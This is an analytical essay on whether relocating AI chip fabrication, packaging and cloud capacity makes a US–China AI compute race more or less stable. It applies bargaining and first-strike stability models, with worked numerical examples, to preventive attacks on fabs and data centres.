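# Does moving chip fabrication and cloud capacity make an AI compute race more or less stable?

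## What can be moved, and what stability means

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips called AI accelerators, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI. Most leading developers say they want more of these chips than they can get. One company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of the best ones, and its main factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Data centres that draw as much electricity as a town are also hard to hide.

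Governments and companies have begun to spread this capacity out. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and cloud companies rent out computing power across borders. The usual argument for these moves is that they insure against losing a supplier. They also change a rival's incentives, because a state that can move, license or rebuild its compute may give the rival less reason to attack, or a reason to attack sooner. No state has yet gone to war over AI compute, so the evidence comes from theory, the chip industry's record, games and older conflicts.

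### From design to data centre

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides AI chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Technicians then mount the chip in a server, and the server in a data-centre rack.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for about two-thirds of the computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators, as does Huawei in China. Design needs little physical plant, but it does need specialised software, most of which comes from three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA). Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,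 and Social Transformation*, still considers this stage difficult to replace, because the software, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications have to fit one another.

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a fab, a plant that builds chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. The fab prints the pattern of each layer with light (lithography), and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A fab that has ASML's machines still needs etching, deposition and inspection equipment from American and Japanese makers, as well as wafers and light-sensitive chemicals, for which Japan is a leading source. One missing chemical can stop production, and Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

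Advanced chip fabrication is concentrated in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives the same figure for the share of the most advanced logic chips made in Taiwan. Lower figures usually cover the whole contract-manufacturing market, including older chips, as in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

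The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor to make an accelerator, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method has the trade name CoWoS, and the company holds more than 90% of the market for it, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS News. By Epoch AI's count, four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, so packaging and memory, rather than fabs, limited production that year. A country that built a fab at home but still sent the wafers to Taiwan for packaging would have moved little of the supply chain.

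Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build many of the servers, but 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

An attacker could therefore target either chip production or the installed stock. Destroying fabs or packaging plants in Taiwan would stop the flow of new chips but leave every installed chip running. Destroying data centres would remove part of the stock while factories continued to make replacements. Neither loss would take full effect immediately. Processors leave the fab line about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, so if the fabs were destroyed but the packaging plants survived, deliveries would stop after roughly four months.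 Installed chips stay useful for longer, and Epoch AI found that the median leading AI chip was still training a frontier model 3.9 years after its release.

### Four ways to relocate

Relocation means moving capacity to another jurisdiction, or building or licensing equivalent capacity there. Building a new fab abroad is the slowest way, and the hardest to undo because moving a working fab back is impractical. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Licensing a process, in which a chipmaker gives another manufacturer its recipes and training, can be faster if the licensee already owns a suitable fab, but the chipmaker cannot take the knowledge back once the licensee's engineers have it. Shipping finished chips takes days or weeks, and the owner can ship them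 back if the host government lets them leave. Renting capacity through the cloud can take hours and moves no hardware, but it lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow.

Chips are also smuggled across borders. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American export controls generally permitted at the time, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. A government can withdraw such permission, and the customers would then lose that capacity.

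New fabs and licences increase the supply of new chips, whereas shipping chips and renting servers only redistribute existing ones. This difference affects reconstitution time, the time a state needs to restore lost chip output or computing capacity. A government that has rented servers on three continents can quickly replace a bombed data centre, but those servers don't help it replace TSMC's chip output. Marciniak similarly argues that diversification has to be judged at each stage of production, because a second chip designer adds little security if both designers depend on the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier.

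### The vocabulary of attack and stability

Most of the terms used here come from the study of nuclear weapons. A state makes a *preventive attack* because it expects its position to be worse later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon, because Israeli leaders expected to face one eventually. A state makes a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to strike. Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders believed an attack was imminent.

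Writers on AI often blur preemptive and preventive attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) discusses a "preemptive attack" on American data centres and fabs that would be meant to stop a project before its completion. That is a preventive attack in the stricter usage. The difference matters in practice because measures that reassure a government that fears an imminent attack may do nothing to reassure one that fears what the balance of power will be in five years.

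A state may launch a preventive attack because it sees a *closing window*, the time left before an attack that would work now would achieve little. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) applies this idea to American efforts to deter China, which could lead Beijing to use force before its prospects worsen. The argument concerns deterrence in general, but the same logic applies to moving chip fabrication, because a fab under construction in Arizona could also close a window.

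*First-strike stability* means that neither side would gain much by striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker knows it could not find them all in a surprise attack and that the victim could still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman cite a joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by prioritizing weapons that could survive one.

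*Arms-race stability* means that neither side feels pressed to build faster because of what the other is building. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences helped achieve this, because a country that faces few interceptors needs fewer missiles to get past them. *Escalation* is a step up in the scale or means of a conflict, as when a state answers a cyberattack on a data centre with a missile strike.

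These conditions need not improve together. A second set of fabs might improve first-strike stability by leaving a rival with no decisive target in a crisis, but the prospect of so many more chips might also lead the rival to speed up its own programme.

### Whether a lead is worth fighting over

None of this matters much if a lead in compute is just a commercial advantage. It could be more than that if an intelligence explosion is possible, meaning a cycle in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. At each step, a state with more chips can train stronger systems and run more copies of them, so a modest lead could quickly become a very large one.

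*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists military fears about very capable AI. It might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile, and either would undo the adversary's nuclear deterrent. States have gone to war before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

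The political scientist James Fearon, as reported by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before they matter much. Sceptics of rapid economic change add that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Preventive war also faces obstacles. Policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they do not rule it out, especially if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States accepted a risk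 of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

The danger to stability can be real even if the doubters are right, because an attack depends on what leaders believe about the value of compute. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that relocation makes a race more stable. If capacity is spread across several countries, no single site is worth attacking, because a rival would bring on a full war and destroy only part of the capacity. The premise comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes Taiwan as a sole-source chokepoint, argues that a Chinese invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and urges states to build advanced fabs on their own soil. On this view, every working fab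 outside Taiwan reduces what a rival would gain by invading the island.

A leader in Beijing who cared only about the AI race might see a gain in shutting TSMC down, but one who cared about Chinese industry would see a heavy loss. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate traces chips through the whole economy, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about frontier AI, so both claims may be true.

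The opposing hypothesis is that relocation makes the race less stable. Fabs take years to build, in plain view. A rival who thinks Taiwan's plants are worth attacking now, but will matter much less once their replacements are running, has to act before then or lose the option. Relocation could also reduce what China would lose by attacking, since China buys chips from Taiwan too. Writing in Asia Times in 2025, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu describes the common argument that moving production away would weaken China's reason to hold back (the "silicon shield"). He also gives the contrary theory, that the chips are themselves a reason to invade. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that China would gain from capturing the fabs, since it could not run them without American and allied equipment.

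The two hypotheses point in opposite directions, but they largely concern different periods. The calming hypothesis applies after a move is complete, and the closing-window argument applies while it is under way. The same fab in Arizona could make an attack more tempting in 2027 and pointless in 2035. The effect on stability therefore depends largely on how long the transition lasts and whether a strike during it would set the other side back.

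Relocation may also have little effect on stability. Roy thinks China's leaders would not risk a war in the Taiwan Strait over an economic or technological issue, and would attack only if they believed Taiwan was moving towards permanent separation and saw no other recourse. If he is right, the location of the fabs affects how much a war would harm the rest of the world but has little effect on whether one starts.

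## Theory: when a shrinking vulnerability invites an early attack

Roy's doubt that Beijing would fight over technology fits an old puzzle about why governments sometimes go to war instead of making a deal. War kills people, is expensive, and often ruins what both sides want. If two governments roughly agree on who would win, they could divide the stakes in proportion to their chances and avoid fighting.

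In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traces governments' failure to settle disputes without war mainly to private information and commitment problems. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate both. A government moving its chip supply out of danger would have reason to claim too early that its replacement fabs work, because a rival who believed the claim would see little point in bombing the originals. The rival therefore has cause to doubt any such announcement.

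The closing-window argument describes a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides are fully informed. They can see a settlement that both prefer to war, but one of them will later gain by breaking it, and no authority above states can enforce it.

### Fearon's inequality

Suppose that each year a rising state proposes how to divide a benefit worth 1 with a declining state. The declining state can accept or go to war, and the winner of a war takes the whole benefit every year from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, from next year onward. War also causes the declining state a one-time loss of c. Both states value a benefit due next year at δ times the same benefit today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Receiving the whole benefit every year is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ).

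If the declining state fights this year, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will use its new strength to demand the largest share it can get without a war. Call that share x₂. Accepting it is worth (1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to the declining state, and fighting next year is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state pushes its demand to the point where these are equal, which is

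x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ).

To buy peace this year, the rising state can give up the whole of this year's benefit. It can't credibly offer more, because from next year it will want x₂ whatever it promises now. The declining state therefore attacks if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ) and replace x₂ with its value:

1 − p₁ − c(1 − δ) > 1 − δp₂ − δc(1 − δ).

Collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

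δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In words, an early attack is rational when the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war.

For illustration, let δ be 0.9, so that the whole benefit is worth 10 over time, and let c be 2 and p₁ be 0.4. Fighting now is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the declining state. If p₂ is 0.7, the rising state will demand nine-tenths of the benefit from next year on, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but both know that the rising state could get more than half from next year on. If p₂ is only 0.45, waiting is worth up to 4.15 and the declining state does not attack.

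Spreading the rise over several years can also prevent an attack. If the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 takes five equal yearly steps, the condition for an attack is not met in any year. In the first year the left side is 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.4 = 0.014, below the threshold of 0.02, and it is smaller still in later years. The rising state can concede enough each year to make up for the other state's loss that year. This is mildly encouraging for a policy that works through fabs, which take years to build. A gradual rise works less well with patient governments, for whom a year's concession is small beside a permanent loss. With δ at 0.99 and a war that costs the same fraction of the total (c = 20), the first of the five steps is enough to bring an attack.

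### What the declining state fears

In this model, as Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone. A Russian promise to hold back would not have helped, because Austria would have had no way to enforce it.

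A government in Beijing could reason the same way about compute. It might think an American attack on China very unlikely and still expect the United States to dictate terms on Taiwan or trade once it had far better AI and fabs that China could not reach. Relocation strengthens that expectation even if it adds no chips. While the fabs are in Taiwan, China could interrupt the supply during a war, which limits what the United States can demand. Once replacements are running elsewhere, the United States is less constrained, and p₂ is higher than it would otherwise be.

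A government also chooses whether to relocate, whereas the inequality takes the rise in power as given. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its new strength or transfer some of it away to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, in this way. Today, a rising state might instead build more slowly or give its rival secure access to some compute. That access would have to be hard to withdraw, so licensing a manufacturing process to the rival would reassure it far more than renting it cloud capacity.

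Promises of restraint might still help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper finds that a credible commitment would be hard to make, and would perhaps require technical breakthroughs, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them. It considers it more realistic that adversaries are unsure, in which case partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

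### Powell's general condition

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war, including those that begin because striking first brings a large military advantage. Let B be the total value to be divided, now and in the future, so B = 1/(1 − δ). Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure by fighting in year t, and M₂(t) what the declining state could secure.

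The rising state will never settle next year for less than it could then take by force. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore this year's benefit plus what will be left over next year, 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. Since 1 + δB equals B, the offer comes to B − δM₁(t+1). The declining state fights if M₂(t) is larger than that. Subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

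War follows when the amount the rising state can take by force grows, over one year, by more than the two states save by not fighting.

Powell then applies this to preventive war. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefit, the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by Δ, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

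If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, an attack becomes worthwhile once the rival's chance of winning is set to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth, the rise has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot increase by more than 100 points. Two nuclear powers that expected any clash to become a general war would therefore have no reason to start one over compute. The model gives more reason to worry about a strike that leaders believe will stay limited, such as sabotage of a packaging plant, because they would expect it to destroy very little of what is at stake.

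Sudden jumps in power can also lead to war. States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. In a later model, Fearon found that this need not cause war as long as small concessions shift power only a little. Powell shows that this result fails if power jumps at some point, as it might when one side gains a mountain pass.

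The chip supply chain may contain a point like that. As long as packaging stays in Taiwan, several new fabs could open elsewhere without much changing Taiwan's value as a target. The plant that completes a supply chain outside Taiwan, quite possibly a packaging plant, would change that value a great deal. If so, the risk of an early attack would rise in the months before that plant opens, and counting new fabs would do little to predict it.

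Powell also describes a different route to war, in which a state may prefer to fight because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An open-ended race to match a rival's data centres could eventually create the same incentive, although compute, unlike missiles, also earns money.

### What resilience buys

Governments that pay for domestic fabs usually describe them as insurance. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, argues that the fabs also give a country bargaining power in peacetime. A country that would suffer less in a conflict will concede less to avoid one, and its adversary knows this and has to demand less.

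Kooi models two countries, Sovereign and Adversary. Sovereign first invests in its industries, then the two bargain over a prize, and then they produce and consume. A country's resilience is its welfare in conflict minus its welfare in peace, normally a negative number, and more resilient countries have numbers closer to zero. Write R for Sovereign's resilience and R* for Adversary's. Let w be Sovereign's bargaining weight, which leaves 1 − w for Adversary, and let b be the part of the prize that Sovereign would hold if the two fought. In peace Sovereign receives

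(1 − w)R − wR* + b.

Suppose the prize is 100, the weights are equal and b = 50 (again, invented numbers). If Sovereign would lose 60 in a conflict and Adversary would lose 40, Sovereign gets −30 + 20 + 50 = 40 and Adversary gets the other 60. If Sovereign then builds fabs at home, cutting its loss in a conflict from 60 to 20, its share of the prize rises to −10 + 20 + 50 = 60 and Adversary's falls to 40, even though no conflict has occurred.

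Private firms will build too few such fabs, according to Kooi, because no customer pays a chipmaker for the bargaining power that its plant gives the country. Kooi therefore favours investment subsidies and finds tariffs the wrong tool for protecting domestic capacity. Kooi also simulates the trade effects of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. If only trade between Taiwan and the United States collapses, extra American capital is worth most in semiconductors. Manufacturers buy chips mainly as inputs, which Kooi models as harder to replace than finished goods, and Taiwan supplies a relatively large share of American chip imports. For the most exposed industries, the value of bringing production home rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017.

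None of this shows that relocation is safe. Adversary's fall from 60 to 40 is the kind of loss that Fearon's declining state fights to prevent. Kooi excludes that possibility by assuming that the two sides always reach a bargain and that Sovereign finishes its investment before the bargaining starts, so Adversary never gets the chance to attack a half-built fab. The model explains well why a government would want to relocate, but a rival that follows the same reasoning will see how much it would lose.

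Sovereign can also gain by making Adversary less resilient. One way is to keep trade cheap in peacetime and threaten to cut it off in a conflict, so that Adversary has more to lose. This is an argument for selling chips to a rival. Whether the sales restrain the rival depends on how long it expects them to continue.

### Expected trade

Trade makes a state richer but also leaves it vulnerable to an embargo. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) argues that leaders' expectations determine which effect dominates. In this account, dependent states are cautious while they expect trade to continue and become dangerous when they expect to lose it. The political scientist Dale Copeland therefore thinks the common view that countries that trade heavily have too much to lose from war is only half right. His main parallel is Japan, which was under an American oil embargo when it attacked in 1941.

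When the article appeared, China depended on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, according to Copeland. Beijing had just responded to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, by launching missiles and sanctioning Taiwanese farm products, but not chips. Copeland took this as a sign that dependence was still restraining China. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island at once to avoid a long decline. A prominent Chinese economist had already said in June 2022 that China should seize the island's chip plants if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland recommended assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwan's chips, but not the Dutch machines used to make them.

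On this theory, current trade figures are a poor guide to the risk of an attack. China could buy a record number of chips from Taiwan in the same year that its leaders conclude the supply will end. A new fab in America might make them more likely to reach that conclusion, since it would put more of the supply under American law. The effect may be small, because American export controls already cover many chips made in Taiwan with American equipment. The host government's statements about future sales could matter more than the fab's location.

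The theory may not apply to chips. Captured fabs would probably stop producing, unlike captured oil fields, and Copeland acknowledges that an invasion might destroy them by accident. The attack would then cause the loss it was meant to prevent. The United States also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, two months after the article, and China did not invade. This doesn't refute the theory, since China could still buy many other chips and could hope to make its own, but it suggests that expectations would have to fall a long way before a state attacked.

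Copeland's account of Russia and Ukraine is closer to the case of relocation, because Russia stood to lose leverage over its customers. The European Union bought about 40% of its natural gas from Russia before the 2022 invasion. In 2010 prospectors found a field in eastern Ukraine with an estimated two trillion cubic metres of gas, and in 2013 Kyiv signed an agreement with Shell to develop it. Ukraine could eventually have stopped buying Russian gas and begun selling its own to Europe. Copeland argues that this prospect added to Vladimir Putin's sense that it was "now or never". The case is weak evidence by itself, since Copeland infers this motive from Russia's situation and ranks fears about NATO and imperial ambition above it. Still, it shows how a customer's search for another supplier can lead the old supplier to think it must act before it loses its leverage.

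### A worked example

The theories above leave it unclear when an attacker would rather wait. The following illustration adds the option of waiting and uses only invented numbers.

An attacker is considering a strike on the plants that make its rival's new AI chips. Depriving the rival of all its new chips is worth 100 to the attacker if the rival's lead in AI proves decisive, and nothing if it doesn't. The attacker puts the probability of a decisive lead at q, and will know next year whether the lead is decisive. Retaliation, sanctions and lost trade would set the value of a strike back by 50. The target plants now make 90% of the rival's new chips, so a strike now would be worth 90, before those losses, if the lead proves decisive.

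Striking now is therefore worth 90q − 50, which is −14 at q = 0.4 and 4 at q = 0.6.

If the attacker waits, it will strike next year only if the lead has proved decisive and the target is still worth attacking. Without relocation, that strike would be worth 90 − 50 = 40, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 at the lower probability and 0.6 × 40 = 24 at the higher one. Waiting is better than striking now in both cases, because the attacker avoids losing 50 in a war over a lead that turns out not to be decisive.

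Now suppose the rival is building plants elsewhere, and the target's share of output will fall to 40% within the year. A strike next year would be worth 40 − 50 = −10 even against a decisive lead, so the attacker would not launch it, and waiting is worth 0. Striking now is still worth −14 at q = 0.4, so the attacker holds off, but at q = 0.6 it is worth 4, so the attacker strikes now.

If the share falls only to 70%, a later strike against a decisive lead is worth 70 − 50 = 20. Waiting is then worth 8 at q = 0.4 and 12 at q = 0.6, and the attacker goes back to waiting in both cases.

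In the final case, the share falls to 40%, but relocation also lowers the cost of a strike next year to 30 because the defender cares less about a place it no longer needs. A strike against a decisive lead would then be worth 40 − 30 = 10. At q = 0.4, waiting is worth 4, and a strike that relocation had ruled out becomes worthwhile again.

| Share at target next year | Cost of a strike next year | q | Strike now | Wait | What the attacker does |
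|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 0.4 | −14 | 16 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |
| 90% | 50 | 0.6 | 4 | 24 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |
| 70% | 50 | 0.4 | −14 | 8 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |
| 70% | 50 | 0.6 | 4 | 12 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |
| 40% | 50 | 0.4 | −14 | 0 | Never strikes |
| 40% | 50 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | Strikes now |
| 40% | 30 | 0.4 | −14 | 4 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |
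| 40% | 30 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | Waits, strikes if the lead is decisive |

The same relocation, to 40% at an unchanged cost, cuts the chance of an attack from 40% to zero when q is 0.4 and raises it from 60% to 100% when q is 0.6. The effect switches direction where 90q equals 50, at a q of about 0.56. A modest change in leaders' beliefs about AI can therefore reverse the policy's effect.

The attacker's choice also depends on whether it can find out if the lead is decisive before the share falls too far for an attack to be worthwhile. Suppose the move takes two years, with the share at 70% after the first and 40% after the second. At q = 0.6, the attacker can wait a year to find out and still have a target worth hitting. The slower move removes the reason to strike immediately but leaves a 60% chance of a strike next year.

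The example leaves out a lot, most obviously the possibility that the lead becomes decisive during the wait, which would make a strike next year too late. Let r be the chance of that, given that the lead will become decisive at some point. Without relocation, waiting at q = 0.6 is worth 24(1 − r), so striking now is better once r exceeds five-sixths. If the share is falling to 70%, the threshold falls to two-thirds. A fast enough AI race can therefore lead to an early attack without any relocation, and with partial relocation a somewhat slower race is enough.

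A real attacker would also learn less in a year than the one in this example. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An attacker that expects to be just as uncertain next year has less reason to wait. The example assumes that every strike succeeds and that the attacker cannot reach the new plants. It ignores the chips already installed in the rival's data centres, which would keep running. It also leaves out bargaining, so the defender cannot buy the attacker off or change its building plans in response to a threat.

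### Preventive attack on AI projects

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND apply the theory of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They set out a framework of variables and use it to examine three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war.

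Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four main variables from the later RAND version: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by using them, and how far leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. The last covers coercive demands as well as war, which is close to Fearon's point about fearing the peace. The pressure to act is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk preventive action.

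Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is gloomier. It starts from Fearon's two causes of war and concludes that they create a significant risk in the period before one state develops superintelligence. There is no past AI war to draw on, so the two works differ because they make different judgements about what leaders will believe. Clark suggests that people who advise governments could make an attack more likely by explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become. In the worked example, this would raise q.

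In this framework, relocation makes an attack harder and more expensive. If developing AGI requires very large computing clusters, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This advice is sound for a network that already exists, but while a government is still building one, its rival has a limited time to attack before doing so becomes harder. The same investment also affects the first variable, because it makes the expected shift in power larger.

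The finding about monopolies also changes who is likely to attack. In the case that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely, a state that already has AGI attacks to stop others from getting it, whereas most discussion of Taiwan's fabs is about China attacking them because it is behind the United States. If the state with AGI were the United States, the targets would be Chinese data centres and chip plants, and moving TSMC's production to Arizona would not protect them. It might even expose them further, because China can threaten to answer an attack on its AI projects by striking Taiwan's fabs, and that threat loses much of its force once America no longer depends on those fabs.

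## Theory: first-strike stability applied to fabs and data centres

China's threat to answer an attack by striking Taiwan's fabs deters an attacker only if China's missiles would survive the attack. Nuclear strategists studied this problem for decades. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first, even if it much prefers peace and does not fear long-term decline.

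### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players' fears of being attacked could reinforce each other until they fought, even though neither wanted to. For example, a householder with a gun might go downstairs and find an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

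Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, a book first published in 1960, worked out an answer with a small model. Peace is worth 1 to each player, and a fight that both start at once is worth 0. A player who attacks by surprise gets h, which is less than 1, and the victim gets −h. Each player also has some probability P of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. A player who faces that risk and holds back can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and one who attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Holding back is better if

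P < 1 − h.

If a surprise attack is worth 0.5, each player will tolerate anything less than a 50% chance that the other attacks for no good reason. If it is worth 0.9, a player will strike first once that chance exceeds 10%.

When players calculate this way, their fears of attack do not compound. Suppose h is 0.5 and each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally. Each can see that a 20% risk is too low to make the other strike in self-defence, so each still puts the risk of being attacked at 20%. If one player's chance of attacking irrationally rises above 50%, both attack at once.

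Schelling concluded that fear compounds when people react to danger by becoming more likely to shoot, but not when they follow a rule for choosing the better option. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of two nervous players has a 5% chance of shooting for no reason, and that every percentage point of danger from the other adds half a point to its own chance of shooting. Each player's chance of shooting settles at 10%. If every point of danger adds nine-tenths of a point instead, it settles at 50%.

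Relocation matters because it changes h. A state that keeps its compute in a few exposed places gives its rival a large reward for a surprise attack. If dispersal cut h from 0.9 to 0.45, the rival would tolerate a 55% risk of irrational attack instead of 10%. Schelling also points out that a player can benefit from being less able to surprise its opponent, because an opponent who feels safe has no need to strike first. A player could even benefit from improving its opponent's warning system at its own expense. For AI, this might mean the United States helping China to protect its data centres from American attack, which would be hard to win support for in Washington.

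### Measuring the advantage of going first

In 1989 Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler quantified Schelling's idea. Kent explains the method in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Analysts of deterrence had usually compared the consequences of attacking with those of doing nothing. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would also compare the consequences of striking first with those of striking second.

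The cost of a nuclear exchange to one side is

C = D(own) + λ[1 − D(rival)],

where D is the share of what a country values that the exchange destroys. The weight λ, which Kent set at 0.3, reflects an assumption that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about damaging the other. If both countries lose 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The index then multiplies two ratios, one for each side:

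index = [C(first) / C(second)] for side A × [C(first) / C(second)] for side B.

An index of 1 means neither side gains by going first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could strike first at no cost. Kent used the index to compare different sets of forces and drew no conclusions from its absolute level. He also kept it separate from panic and false information, which can also start a war but which he did not think anyone could quantify. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, treats mindset, perceptions and fear as part of first-strike stability itself.

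Some of the results surprised supporters of arms control. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the type and posture of forces affected stability more than their numbers did, so cuts alone could reduce it. Sending more submarines to sea in a crisis looks threatening, but it improved stability because it left fewer of them in port for the enemy to destroy. Even missiles hidden in breach of a treaty could improve stability, because the other side could not target them, though Kent's team decided not to emphasise this result.

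The index of first-strike stability was fairly high with no missile defences and with strong defences on both sides, but lower with partial defences. In one of Kent's calculations, each superpower can intercept 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union fires 5,000 at American missile silos, and the 1,200 that get through leave the United States with 800 warheads on land and 3,000 on submarines. Soviet defences can stop all 3,800, so the Soviet Union could survive a missile war, but only by starting it. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that building nationwide defences in competition with the other side's missiles generally erodes stability. Relocating fabs also involves an intermediate stage.

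### Four sites or forty

Suppose two states have ten units of compute each, and each can disable four of the other's sites. A state that keeps its compute in four sites can lose all of it, while one that spreads it equally over forty sites can lose only one unit. Doubling the number of chips at the four sites would not help, because the attacker could still disable them all.

Hardening a site makes an attack on it more likely to fail. If each attack has an even chance of failing, the four-site state expects to lose five units, the same as if it had eight ordinary sites. But it still has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing everything, a risk the eight-site state doesn't face.

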